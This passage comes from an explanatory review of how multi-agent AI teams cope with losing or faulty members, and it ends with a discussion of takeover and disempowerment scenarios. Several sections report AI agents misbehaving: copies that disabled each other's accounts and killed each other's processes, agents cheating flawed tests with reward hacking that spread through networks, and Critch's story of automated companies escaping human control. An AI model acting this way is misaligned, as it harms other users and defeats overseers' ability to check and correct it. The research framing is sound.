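| Garbled instructions | 53.1 | 3.1 | 14.8 | 1.6 |
| Garbled outputs | 54.1 | 9.8 | 7.0 | 8.9 |
| All three | 49.8 | 17.6 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

In the last row, accuracy falls from about 50 per cent to 4 per cent when the team cannot replace agents. That row combines absent agents with agents that do bad work, so the row for terminated agents is better evidence about removal. There, accuracy is 54 per cent with replacement and 3.5 per cent without it, while peer review makes almost no difference because a time limit is enough to reveal an absent agent. Small differences in the table mean little with so few tasks. For instance, without peer review, the team did better under all three faults together than under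 garbled instructions alone.

Without replacement, then, the web team has almost no robustness in terms of group success. Each agent had a 30 per cent chance of termination, and the researchers made sure that every run lost at least one, so some runs lost several. Terminating agents in the same way did much less harm on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, where accuracy was 62 per cent with replacement and 53 per cent without it. Agents building a website need each other's files, but on the science questions they mostly worked out answers separately and then debated them, so a survivor could still answer.

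Lee and colleagues also added MA-Mesh to MetaGPT, a software team with fixed roles such as architect and engineer. On tasks that involved building desktop-style interfaces, MetaGPT scored 71 per cent when nothing went wrong and 7 per cent when agents were terminated. With MA-Mesh, it scored 67 per cent despite the terminations, so the team depended heavily on having its roles filled but very little on which agents filled them.

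A simpler method provides much of this benefit. When the researchers only restarted terminated agents, the web team scored 46 per cent, compared with 54 for MA-Mesh. On the interface tasks, restarting scored 68 and MA-Mesh 71. Restarting failed when the problem was in the agent's instructions. In one test, a malicious prompt made an agent repeat itself until it ran out of time, and the restarted agent received the same prompt. Restarting then scored 13 per cent on the web tasks, while MA-Mesh, which rewrites the role description, scored 58.

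The time limit can also cause a slow agent to be treated as a crashed one. With a limit of 100 seconds, the web team scored 44 per cent under all three faults, compared with 53 per cent with a limit of 200. The shorter limit probably cut off agents that were still doing useful work. Raising the limit to 300 seconds brought no further gain. In a separate test on cloud servers, the researchers overloaded some agents' processors and memory, which delayed their answers and sometimes stopped them altogether. MA-Mesh scored 56 per cent in this test, eight points more than the best alternative.

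In team-formation terms, this is a recoverable team that can replace lost agents very cheaply. The web team still scored 54 per cent when each agent had a 60 per cent chance of termination, because the meta-agent can keep creating replacements. A job cost about 17 cents in total, including 5.5 cents for the proxies and repairs. But the team now depends on the proxies and the meta-agent, which the design assumes never fail. Lee and colleagues leave their protection to the underlying computer infrastructure.

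### From faulty messages to missing agents

Earlier research concentrated on agents that stay on the team but make mistakes. Huang and colleagues (2024) compared several team structures and found that a hierarchy lost the least accuracy when one member was faulty. As remedies, they proposed letting each agent challenge the others' outputs and adding an inspector to read and correct messages.

Lee and colleagues used these two remedies together as their main comparison. On the interface tasks, a team with both scored 68 per cent without faults, 47 per cent with garbled outputs and only 4 per cent with terminated agents. An inspector can correct a bad message but not a missing one. A missing agent is easier to tolerate than a faulty one only if the team has spare copies, and this team could not replace the agents it lost.

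The newer experiments also complicate the earlier finding about structure, because the structure with the smaller drop under faults still had the lower score. When Lee and colleagues made the web team debate instead of choosing its own structure, which was usually sequential, faults lowered its score by 5 points instead of 10. But the debating team scored only 50 per cent without faults, compared with 60, so it still scored lower with them, at 44 per cent compared with 50.

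These results come mostly from GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. Stronger models may make fewer errors and catch more of those made by other agents. When the researchers used GPT-5.4 for only the proxies, accuracy with garbled instructions on the interface tasks rose from 65 to 75 per cent, and the cost of a job rose from 19 cents to $1.62. But a missing agent can't respond however good the model is, so teams will probably still need some kind of replacement.

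### How PANDA recruits spares

MA-Mesh creates a new agent after a loss, while PANDA looks for an existing one and can recruit spares in advance. Laws and Nita-Rotaru designed PANDA for large collections of agents with different owners and no central directory. Each agent keeps its own list of other agents and what they can do.

A user sends a job to any agent, which becomes the entry point and assembles a team. For each capability c that the job requires, the entry point recruits r(c) agents, where r(c) is a redundancy number. Suppose a job needs two agents that can search and one that can write. The entry point asks four searchers how many teams they already belong to and picks the two with the fewest, then chooses one of two writers in the same way. If its list contains too few suitable agents, it broadcasts a request. As before, setting r(c) to k + 1 for every capability makes the team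 k-robust.

The entry point can recruit a separate group of agents for each capability or count one agent towards several capabilities. Separate groups allow more work in parallel, but they require as many agents as the sum of the redundancy numbers. Sharing requires fewer agents, and PANDA picks the shared agents greedily, as a designer with a large pool of candidates would.

To detect crashes, each agent regularly sends a short signal to another agent. If it gets no reply, it asks several others to try, and if they also fail, it announces that the agent is dead. In a large group where each agent signals one random member per round, the chance that a given agent receives no signal is about 37 per cent, so it takes an average of 1/(1 − 0.37), or about 1.6, rounds before another agent checks on a crashed one. An agent that learns it has been wrongly declared dead can announce that it is still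 running.

After a crash, the team follows a swap protocol. It removes the lost agent from the list for each capability that the agent covered. If one of the two searchers has crashed, the other takes over its unfinished steps. If the only writer has crashed, the agent that noticed the crash searches its own list for a replacement. If it finds none, it broadcasts a request.

The replacement also needs the work done so far. In a chain, each agent keeps a copy of what it handed over until the next agent confirms that it has passed its own work on. If the next agent crashes before confirming, its predecessor sends the copy to a replacement. Occasionally the crashed agent had already passed on its work, so the reissue leaves two versions of the job in progress. PANDA numbers each reissue so that later agents can discard the older version. In a star, the orchestrator can save its plan and results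 with another agent, which starts a new orchestrator from that point if the first one disappears.

Laws and Nita-Rotaru tested a team of ten agents running GPT-5.4 mini on questions that require information from two Wikipedia pages. In one experiment, at least one agent crashed during every question and was absent from then on. In another, one agent stayed but always returned an irrelevant search result. They did not test slow agents separately. They compared the team with Magentic-One, which has a central orchestrator; AgentNet, which works as a chain; and Internet of Agents, which arranges agents in a tree. They measured accuracy by how many words an answer shared with the correct one.

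| System | Questions answered despite a crash | Accuracy after a crash | Accuracy with a wrong agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 0% | 0 | 52 |
| AgentNet | 0% | 0 | 2 |
| Internet of Agents | 0% | 0 | 27 |
| PANDA, star | 100% | 72 | 71 |
| PANDA, chain | 100% | 68 | 69 |
| PANDA, mesh | 100% | 72 | 79 |

The first column counts any answer, right or wrong, so the accuracy figures are more informative. Without faults, PANDA's star, chain and mesh scored 74, 76 and 79, so crashes lowered accuracy by 2 to 8 points. The other systems' zeros occurred because their software had no procedure for a missing reply. The researchers did not try adding a simple restart to those systems, so the zeros do not show that the tasks needed PANDA's more elaborate mechanisms. The results for MA-Mesh suggest that a restart might have recovered much of the loss.

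Magentic-One did far better when an agent gave wrong answers than when one was absent. An agent that gives wrong answers still keeps the conversation going, and every other agent in this test could search all of Wikipedia. When the researchers gave each half of the agents a different part of Wikipedia, Magentic-One's accuracy with an agent giving wrong answers fell from 52 to 7. It could not replace the faulty agent, and fewer of the others could find the missing information.

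In PANDA's experiments, the star scored higher with crashes (68) than without them (55) when each agent had only half of Wikipedia. Perhaps some replacements could search the half that the original agent could not, but the paper does not explain the difference. The experiments also do not separate crashes of the orchestrator from crashes of other agents, so they are weak evidence that saving the orchestrator's plan works in practice.

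PANDA can also give the same step to several agents and accept the first answer that arrives. No one has to notice a lost agent first, just as when each relay agent sent its message through both of the others. But PANDA could accept a wrong answer if it arrives first. In the mesh, spare agents can instead debate the answer, which is slower but gives them a chance to catch a mistake.

### Handing over unfinished work

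A replacement agent may need to know little more than what remains to be done. *DRAMA* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of handover with up to five simulated agents doing household tasks. In some runs agents left partway through, and in others they later came back or a newcomer replaced them. For each task, DRAMA ranks the agents by how free they are and how close they are to the task's probable location. The first agent does the task, the second watches for signs that the first has stopped and takes over if it has, and the third backs up the second.

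All five methods compared with DRAMA failed when agents dropped out, because they couldn't reassign unfinished tasks. To compare speeds, Zhao and colleagues then gave every method the final goal and the team's progress so far. When a team of four lost one member, DRAMA needed 57 steps on average, and four of the five other methods needed between 59 and 62. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from this information, while DRAMA's other features saved a few more steps.

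DRAMA needed 50 steps with all four agents present throughout and 60 with only three from the start. The team that lost an agent partway fell in between, taking about 14 per cent longer than the full team. It was robust in the sense that it still succeeded, but not in the sense that it lost no performance. Losing an agent midway did less harm here than never having it, because the agent had already done some of the work and the others could build on it.

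### What the loss means for the agents that remain

These five studies score the team's reports, completed tasks, software checks or answers. None measures whether the remaining agents reach goals of their own. This is reasonable for PublicAgent and MA-Mesh, because their agents have no goals apart from the team's.

The extra load on a replacement agent matters more in PANDA, where agents have different owners and can serve several teams at once. If an agent takes over a crashed agent's work for one team under PANDA's first-come, first-served option, jobs already in its queue are unaffected, but later jobs wait longer. Another team may therefore miss a deadline even though the first team succeeds. Laws and Nita-Rotaru reduce this risk by choosing less busy agents when they assemble a team, but they do not report how a crash in one team affects the others. Comparing the other teams' waiting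 times with and without a crash would be a simple way to measure this.

Owners may also have little reason to supply spares. PANDA includes no payment scheme, so an agent that waits in reserve, or whose answer arrives second, earns its owner nothing for that job. Like a spare contributor to a shared task, it may do better by leaving. Active members have more incentive to do good work, because the swap protocol lets a team drop an agent that keeps returning bad work.

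InteractGen includes office workers, who certainly have goals of their own. During a three-month trial, they carried out 31 per cent of the subtasks, often those that required judgement or dexterity. They rated their comfort with the system's requests at 4.2 out of 5, and 81 per cent agreed that it made them more productive. Of the figures in the five studies, these come closest to measuring the other members' success. But Sun and colleagues did not compare days when a robot was missing with days when all were working. If a robot breaks down and the Assigner passes its errands to people, the team's success rate could stay the same while those people get less of their own work done.

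The agents may also depend on something outside the team, such as a shared language model. In the main MA-Mesh experiments, every agent, proxy and replacement used the same model, as did every agent in the PANDA tests. When Lee and colleagues disrupted the connection between some agents and the model, MA-Mesh still scored 56 per cent, but the other agents could reach the model normally. If the model itself became unavailable, the whole team would stop at once, including any replacement that used the same model. A spare running on a different model would protect against this if it could do the job with the same instructions.

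## Swarms of similar AI agents that avoid depending on each other

A group of agents that are all copies of one model should be easy to repair, because any copy can replace any other. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes experiments with such groups. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository. Some swarms were free to form their own teams, while others were given a list of roles or a chief executive to obey. These arrangements made little difference, and all the games were bad.

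The swarms differed more in how they worked together. Anthropic measured the share of proposed code changes that agents merged into the main version, and how much agents worked on each other's files. For each file an agent worked on, the second measure takes the proportion that other agents wrote. It averages these proportions, giving more weight to files the agent mostly wrote itself. An agent that wrote 90 per cent of one file and 10 per cent of another scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

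Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but merged few of their changes, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but the typical agent rarely edited a file that another agent was working on. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while sharing relatively more of the work.

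Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflict by keeping to separate files, but this doesn't make agents independent. If one agent writes a game's combat rules and another writes monsters that use those rules, the game needs both pieces of work, even though neither agent has edited the other's file.

Anthropic did not remove any agents from these swarms, so the results do not show how well the swarms would cope with losing one. Merged code stays in the repository after its author leaves, so the other agents might lose nothing. But if an agent leaves a half-finished file that no other agent has opened, its replacement has to work out what the file was for. Working in separate files could therefore make agents less dependent on each other day to day, but make the loss of one harder to recover from. Researchers could test this by stopping one agent after six hours, both in swarms that share files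 and in swarms that don't.

The closest evidence on removing agents comes from swarms of different sizes. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of changes merged fell steeply between 10 agents and 80, so an agent's changes may have been more likely to be merged in a smaller swarm. But a larger swarm can still merge more changes in total, and comparing 10 agents with 80 provides little evidence about the effect of removing one.

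Some tasks create fewer dependencies between agents. Anthropic also asked 45 agents to search 15 open-source projects for security flaws and review each other's findings. If one agent misses a flaw, the others can still find different ones. The Mythos Preview swarm found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for separate agents that used about a quarter as much text. Roughly half of the 266 were outside the directories assigned to the separate agents, and inside those directories the two methods used about the same amount of text per flaw. The swarm's agents also built tools and specialised, which may have made some of them harder to replace.

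Coordination has improved since these experiments. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that shared a database and reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A computer can check each step of such a proof, but agents in the game got no feedback on the quality of their colleagues' work.

### Copies that make the same choices

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to build something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to each other, yet those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

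Similar agents can do much more harm by choosing the same plan than by choosing the same name. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and they flooded it with requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Removing one of these agents wouldn't hurt the others and would leave them slightly more capacity, but they would go on flooding the system.

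Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude.

### Why copies are weak spares

Similarity matters most when agents check each other's answers. Suppose n agents, where n is odd, vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The chance that a particular set of k agents is right and the others are wrong is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. There are C(n, k) sets of that size, so the chance that the majority is right is

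P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2.

If three agents make independent errors and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). When each is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right 51.2 + 38.4 = 89.6 per cent of the time. If one agent leaves and the other two settle ties by tossing a coin, they are both right 64 per cent of the time and split 32 per cent of the time. The coin picks the right answer in half of the splits, so their accuracy is 64 + 16 = 80 per cent, the same as one agent alone.

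Now suppose that 15 per cent of questions mislead every copy, and that each copy errs independently on about 5.9 per cent of the rest. Each copy's overall accuracy is still 80 per cent.

| Number of voters | All errors independent | 15% of questions mislead every copy | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.2% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 85.0% | 80.0% |

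In the third column, adding copies cannot raise accuracy above 85 per cent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) states the general rule that if every member of a group gets the same questions wrong, and these are a proportion β of the total, no method that picks one of the members' answers can be right on more than 1 − β of the questions. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems and found 17 problems that every model got wrong, so β was about 5 per cent even in this varied group.

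A second way to measure the loss is to ask how many independent votes a group is worth. If the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ, the answer is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 small and medium-sized open-weight models to estimate quantities that are hard to look up. The median correlation between two answers from the same model was 0.906, which makes thirty answers equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7 per cent. Three rounds of debate brought the answers much closer together but left the shared error unchanged.

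Agreement among copies is therefore poor evidence that they are right. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* calls this failure "monoculture collapse" and warns that it looks like successful corroboration to someone monitoring the system.

Mixing models protects against shared errors less than the number of models suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, close to the best single judge's 71.8 per cent and well below the roughly 94 per cent predicted for independent judges. Newer models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

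A copy can still replace an agent that has crashed, as the failover systems in the previous section showed.

### A fact that only one agent knows

Agents with equal skills can still be irreplaceable if they know different things. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which shared facts favour a wrong choice and facts known only to individual members favour the right one. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives the example of four agents choosing where to evacuate. They all know that a bridge leads to a town with well-supplied hotels. One agent also knows that the river's surface is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water.

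If the agent that knows about the dam is missing, the bridge looks safe. Another copy of the same model could not replace that agent, because it would have the same abilities but would not know about the dam. Under the k + 1 rule, knowledge of the dam counts as a skill that only one agent has.

A removal test might miss the importance of an agent that holds a decisive fact, because groups often ignore what that agent knows. In Anthropic's version, four copies of a model discussed a decision with two options, such as whom to hire, and then voted. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups running other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance, though a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Removing the agent with the decisive fact from one of these weaker groups could lower its score by at most 36 percentage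 points, because the group was usually wrong even with every agent present.

Li and colleagues found that the difficulty was getting agents to share the facts they held. On 18 tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents were right 4 per cent of the time, but this rose to 93 per cent when every agent had to disclose everything it knew in the first round. A lighter rule, under which each agent shared one or two facts and a reason to doubt the leading option, raised accuracy to 80 per cent. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but most of the newer models in Anthropic's test had the same weakness.

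Disclosure should also make the group more robust. Once the agent has told the others about the dam, they can choose correctly even if it leaves.

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, found that teams of four agents scored 6 to 41 per cent below their best member on standard tests, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's. This also limited the damage from a member instructed to sabotage the team, because no single member had much influence.

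### Harm from an agent that stays

Some groups would do better without certain members. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to port the same program, each to a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Each had a clear path to success alone. Together, they disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept killing each other's processes. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce, while in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 the conflict ended by force or was never settled.

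Conflict between agents can also be less open. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated users who shared resources such as a budget or a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody.

An agent can also do harm by setting a bad example. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that cheat on a programming task to pass an automatic check. One of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions told agents to report a task they could not complete and forbade code tailored to the test. In networks of 256 agents, each agent worked on the problem alone but could see the latest code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round.

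Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Each agent in these networks could solve the problem or report the faulty test alone, so the group could have lost any member without harm. It was still vulnerable to what a single member did while present.

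Agents near a cheater may differ from the rest in other ways, so the experiments in which Vaid chose what each agent saw are stronger evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating. Adding one cheat marked as accepted to a shared record raised cheating by the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, from 44 to 96 per cent. The effect was not universal. All 3,055 submissions on a second problem in the networks followed the rule, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

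Expelling a cheating agent may not stop the cheating from spreading, because the agent's code can remain in the record. When an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat but left the cheats visible, 34 per cent of the agents that saw one still cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread.

Honest agents can greatly reduce cheating by warning the others. When agents could see one cheater and received no warning, 61 of 80 cheated. That number fell to 12 after one honest teammate posted a warning in the chat, and to 2 after two warnings. Losing the only agent that warns the others would therefore be much worse than losing one of two such agents. Warnings helped far less once the record had marked the cheat as accepted.

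An agent that cheats may even look indispensable. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that cheating can lead a system to send more tasks to the agents that cheat. If a developer removed such an agent and measured the team with the same flawed check the agent had exploited, the score would fall, and the developer might conclude that the team needed the agent.

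One defence is to let agents see less of each other's work. Bakker (2026), in *Full Visibility Makes Agent Swarms Converge Prematurely*, ran swarms of 32 coding agents on an optimisation problem. When every agent could see all the others' programs, tricks that exploited the local grader spread through the swarm in all four runs. When each agent could see only three or six others, the tricks stopped spreading in 12 of 13 runs, and the swarms kept a wider variety of solutions. But the same restriction could do harm in a hidden-profile task, where an agent that holds crucial information has to reach all the others before they act.

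## An automated economy that may not need people

In the examples so far, designers mostly wanted robustness because the group was doing useful work, but a process can also keep going after people want it to stop. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes "robust agent-agnostic processes", which tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps.

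Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The people at the front choose the route, but different people may be at the front at different times. He adds that if you want to keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to talk the whole group out of going.

### The production web

Critch's main story begins when companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all companies adopt it. The most automated ones, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, trade more and more with one another, until together they can operate without anything from outside. Critch calls this network the production web. It sells people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that it harms consumers.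 By the time people are sure that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut down the well-defended factories. The companies eventually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines do not.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep the companies' business, and countries with strict rules either relax them or fall behind countries with looser ones. The ending stays the same because business keeps moving from slower producers to faster ones. If one company refuses to automate, its customers go to one that has automated.

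Replacing a machine with a person may not help either. In another of Critch's stories, two countries each threaten total retaliation against any attack, and a false alarm starts a war that kills everyone. The outcome is the same whether a computer launches the weapons or an officer launches them under orders.

The web story assumes that inefficient companies soon lose out. A reader whose review was published with the post objects that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel. Such delays would give people time to respond, but the pressure to automate would remain.

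The web can do without any one company throughout the story. The table shows what else changes.

| Who is removed | Early in the story | Late in the story |
|---|---|---|
| One company | The others carry on | The others carry on |
| All the automated companies | People buy from other suppliers | People lose basic necessities |
| One person | Little changes | Little changes |
| All people | The companies stop | The companies carry on |

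One worker's absence rarely stopped an economy even before automation. People had influence because they were hard to replace all at once, which is why strikes can work. A test that removes one person at a time would therefore miss the important change in this story, which is that the companies can eventually do without people as a group.

### Causes when no company was necessary

If the web would have formed even if any one company had been absent, each company can argue that its own choice made no difference. Under the "but for" test used in law, an act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. By this test, no single company in the story caused the outcome.

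The test fails when something else would have produced the same result. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl give the example of two fires heading for a house. Fire A gets there first and burns the house down. Fire B would have destroyed it anyway, but most people, and many juries, would still call fire A the cause. Halpern and Pearl therefore ask whether the outcome depends on the event under some suitable change of circumstances. If fire B had never started, the house would have survived without fire A. Deciding which changes to allow is difficult, because the same reasoning would make fire B a cause if we supposed that fire A had never started.

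*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares three versions of this definition. Suppose that ten companies join the web and that it needs eight to sustain itself. Under the first two versions, each of the ten is a cause of the web's survival, because we may imagine that two of the others had stayed out. The web would then have exactly eight members and would fail if one more left.

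Under Halpern's newest version, a cause is a set of companies whose joint refusal would have prevented the web, with no company in the set that could be left out. We cannot change what the other companies did. Any three of the ten companies form such a set, so each set of three is a cause and each company is part of one.

This version does let us hold facts fixed as they actually were, which matters when a rival is waiting to step in. Suppose company A automates the banks, and company B would have done so a month later. B actually did nothing, so we hold that fixed. If A had held back too, the banks would not have been automated, so A is a cause and B is not, even though B would have replaced A. Critch's processes are robust largely because of such replacements, so this case matters most for them.

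Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines an agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that agent. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) applies this to elections. In a 6–5 victory, each voter for the winner has a responsibility of 1. This falls to 1/6 in an 11–0 victory and 1/501 in a 1,001–0 victory. In the web of ten, two other companies would have to stay out before the web depended on any one member, so each company's responsibility is 1/3.

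If contributors are interchangeable and the result survives the loss of any r of them but no more, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/(r + 1). The more robust a process is, therefore, the less responsible each participant is for its result. The degrees do not have to add up to 1. The ten companies' degrees add up to more than 3, so adding participants does not make the total disappear.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the responsibility an agent should have expected given what it knew. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) repeats an example in which ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows which. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a blame of 1/10. Similarly, if a company thought the web was equally likely to need eight members or all ten, its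 blame is ½ × 1/3 + ½ × 1 = 2/3, even if two members later turn out to be spare.

These verdicts depend on which variables the model includes, as Halpern and Pearl emphasise. If the model includes whether the companies have a binding agreement to limit automation, the lack of an agreement can be a cause even by the "but for" test. Critch similarly treats the companies' choices and the competitive pressure as compatible explanations, like a chemist's and a biologist's accounts of the same body. The first is a reason to change what the companies want, and the second is a reason to change the rules under which they compete. In the web of ten, an agreement between three companies would be enough if nobody took their place.

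### Would aligned companies still serve their owners?

In the discussion below Critch's post, the AI safety researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano argued that the story depends on a more familiar failure, misalignment, in which AI systems don't try to do what their owners want. Kosoy said that the programs in the story are clearly not aligned with their owners, and that owners of aligned programs could let them work out how to cooperate. Christiano asked why a company would stop benefiting its shareholders if every program in it was trying to benefit them. Such a company would automate and trade like any other, but it would spend the proceeds on what its shareholders wanted, which presumably includes food and air.

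Christiano also doubted that competition would eliminate such companies quickly. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99 per cent of income, and a second owner reinvests only 95 per cent and spends the rest. Christiano estimated that the second owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of each owner's wealth is proportional to the fraction of income reinvested, the fall is only about a third. Carl Shulman, another participant, added that a handful of governments are powerful enough to force a slowdown, and that honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else.

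Critch replied that the failure lies in bargaining between companies. In his account, a board of directors meets regularly with its AI chief executive to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them, even though the AI warns that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but no board wants its company to be the only one that does.

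Christiano sees a standard case of misalignment in an AI that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board really wants. His disagreement with Critch was partly about the word, since Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree. But they also disagreed about what researchers should do. Christiano thought aligning each system with its owner was the easiest way to reduce the danger, while Critch thought an additional researcher would do more good by working on agreements between companies and between countries.

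*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) supports part of Critch's reply with a model in which companies lose customers when they replace workers with AI. Suppose there are ten companies, and automating saves a company 3 but makes its former workers spend 10 less, a loss spread evenly over all ten. Each company gains 3 − 1 = 2 by automating, whatever the others do, but if all ten automate, each loses 7 (3 − 10 = −7). A promise not to automate would not hold, because each company would gain by breaking it. A tax of 9, equal to the harm a company does to the other nine, would make automating unprofitable.

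The companies in this model faithfully pursue their owners' profits and still leave the owners worse off, so alignment with owners does not guarantee the owners a good result. The companies still need people as customers, but that need does not restrain them, because nine tenths of the lost sales fall on others. However, the model covers lost profits, which are far less serious than extinction, and a government can fix the problem with a tax. The possibility of Critch's more serious failure therefore depends on whether governments keep both the power and the will to act.

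### Institutions that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments may lose the will to serve people. It gives two reasons why institutions serve people now. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. AI that replaces human work removes this dependence and can then weaken people's deliberate control.

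A state funded by income tax needs a productive population. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders, and officials, who use their own judgement. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits to a rentier state, which relies on revenue from a source such as oil and therefore has less reason to give its citizens a say. They make a similar argument about culture. An ideology that ruins its community usually disappears with it, but AI systems could keep spreading the ideology.

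Using one institution to repair another may only move the problem. If people who have lost their wages live on state support, they depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

The evidence from rentier states supports some of this. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI before governments lose interest in their citizens. But it goes too far in describing most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, since Saudi Arabia and Oman are rich countries. Oil states are better evidence that people can lose influence than that they will lose their livelihoods. Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

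An economy may also stop needing workers as savers. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, define "breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of machines and AI can pay for further automation. Suppose automation requires 40 units of investment a year, and the owners of machines and AI save 35. The remaining 5 must come from workers' savings, so if automation cuts wages too fast, workers can't save enough to fund more of it. Once the owners save 40, falling wages no longer slow automation in this way. Average pay in the remaining jobs can hold steady or rise while total wages shrink, so someone watching only average pay might miss the change.

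The owners in that example could all be human, which is the main point of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply to Kulveit and colleagues. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to whoever owns the capital, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them heavily. So unless AI systems are misaligned, a few people would probably hold most of the power. The reply argues that the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies are unlikely to lose control as well, because they are few enough to reach an agreement and truthful AI could warn them in time. It estimates that the disempowerment of everyone, with alignment solved, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

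This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone will lose power, but it is little comfort to most people. Capital may not protect its owners for long either. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

Other critics expect more resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows them down, even though people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and may do so before the technology arrives. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new kind of company for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote and regulate. These replies are convincing for the early stages. For later stages,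 they assume part of what is in dispute, since protests and elections have worked partly because governments needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

Jobs checking AI's work may not last either. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that experts learn by doing routine work as juniors. If AI takes over that work, nobody gets the training needed to check it later. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win but their work does not reflect their human members' values, human influence can shrink even though people still hold the jobs.

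### Does mutual need sustain cooperation?

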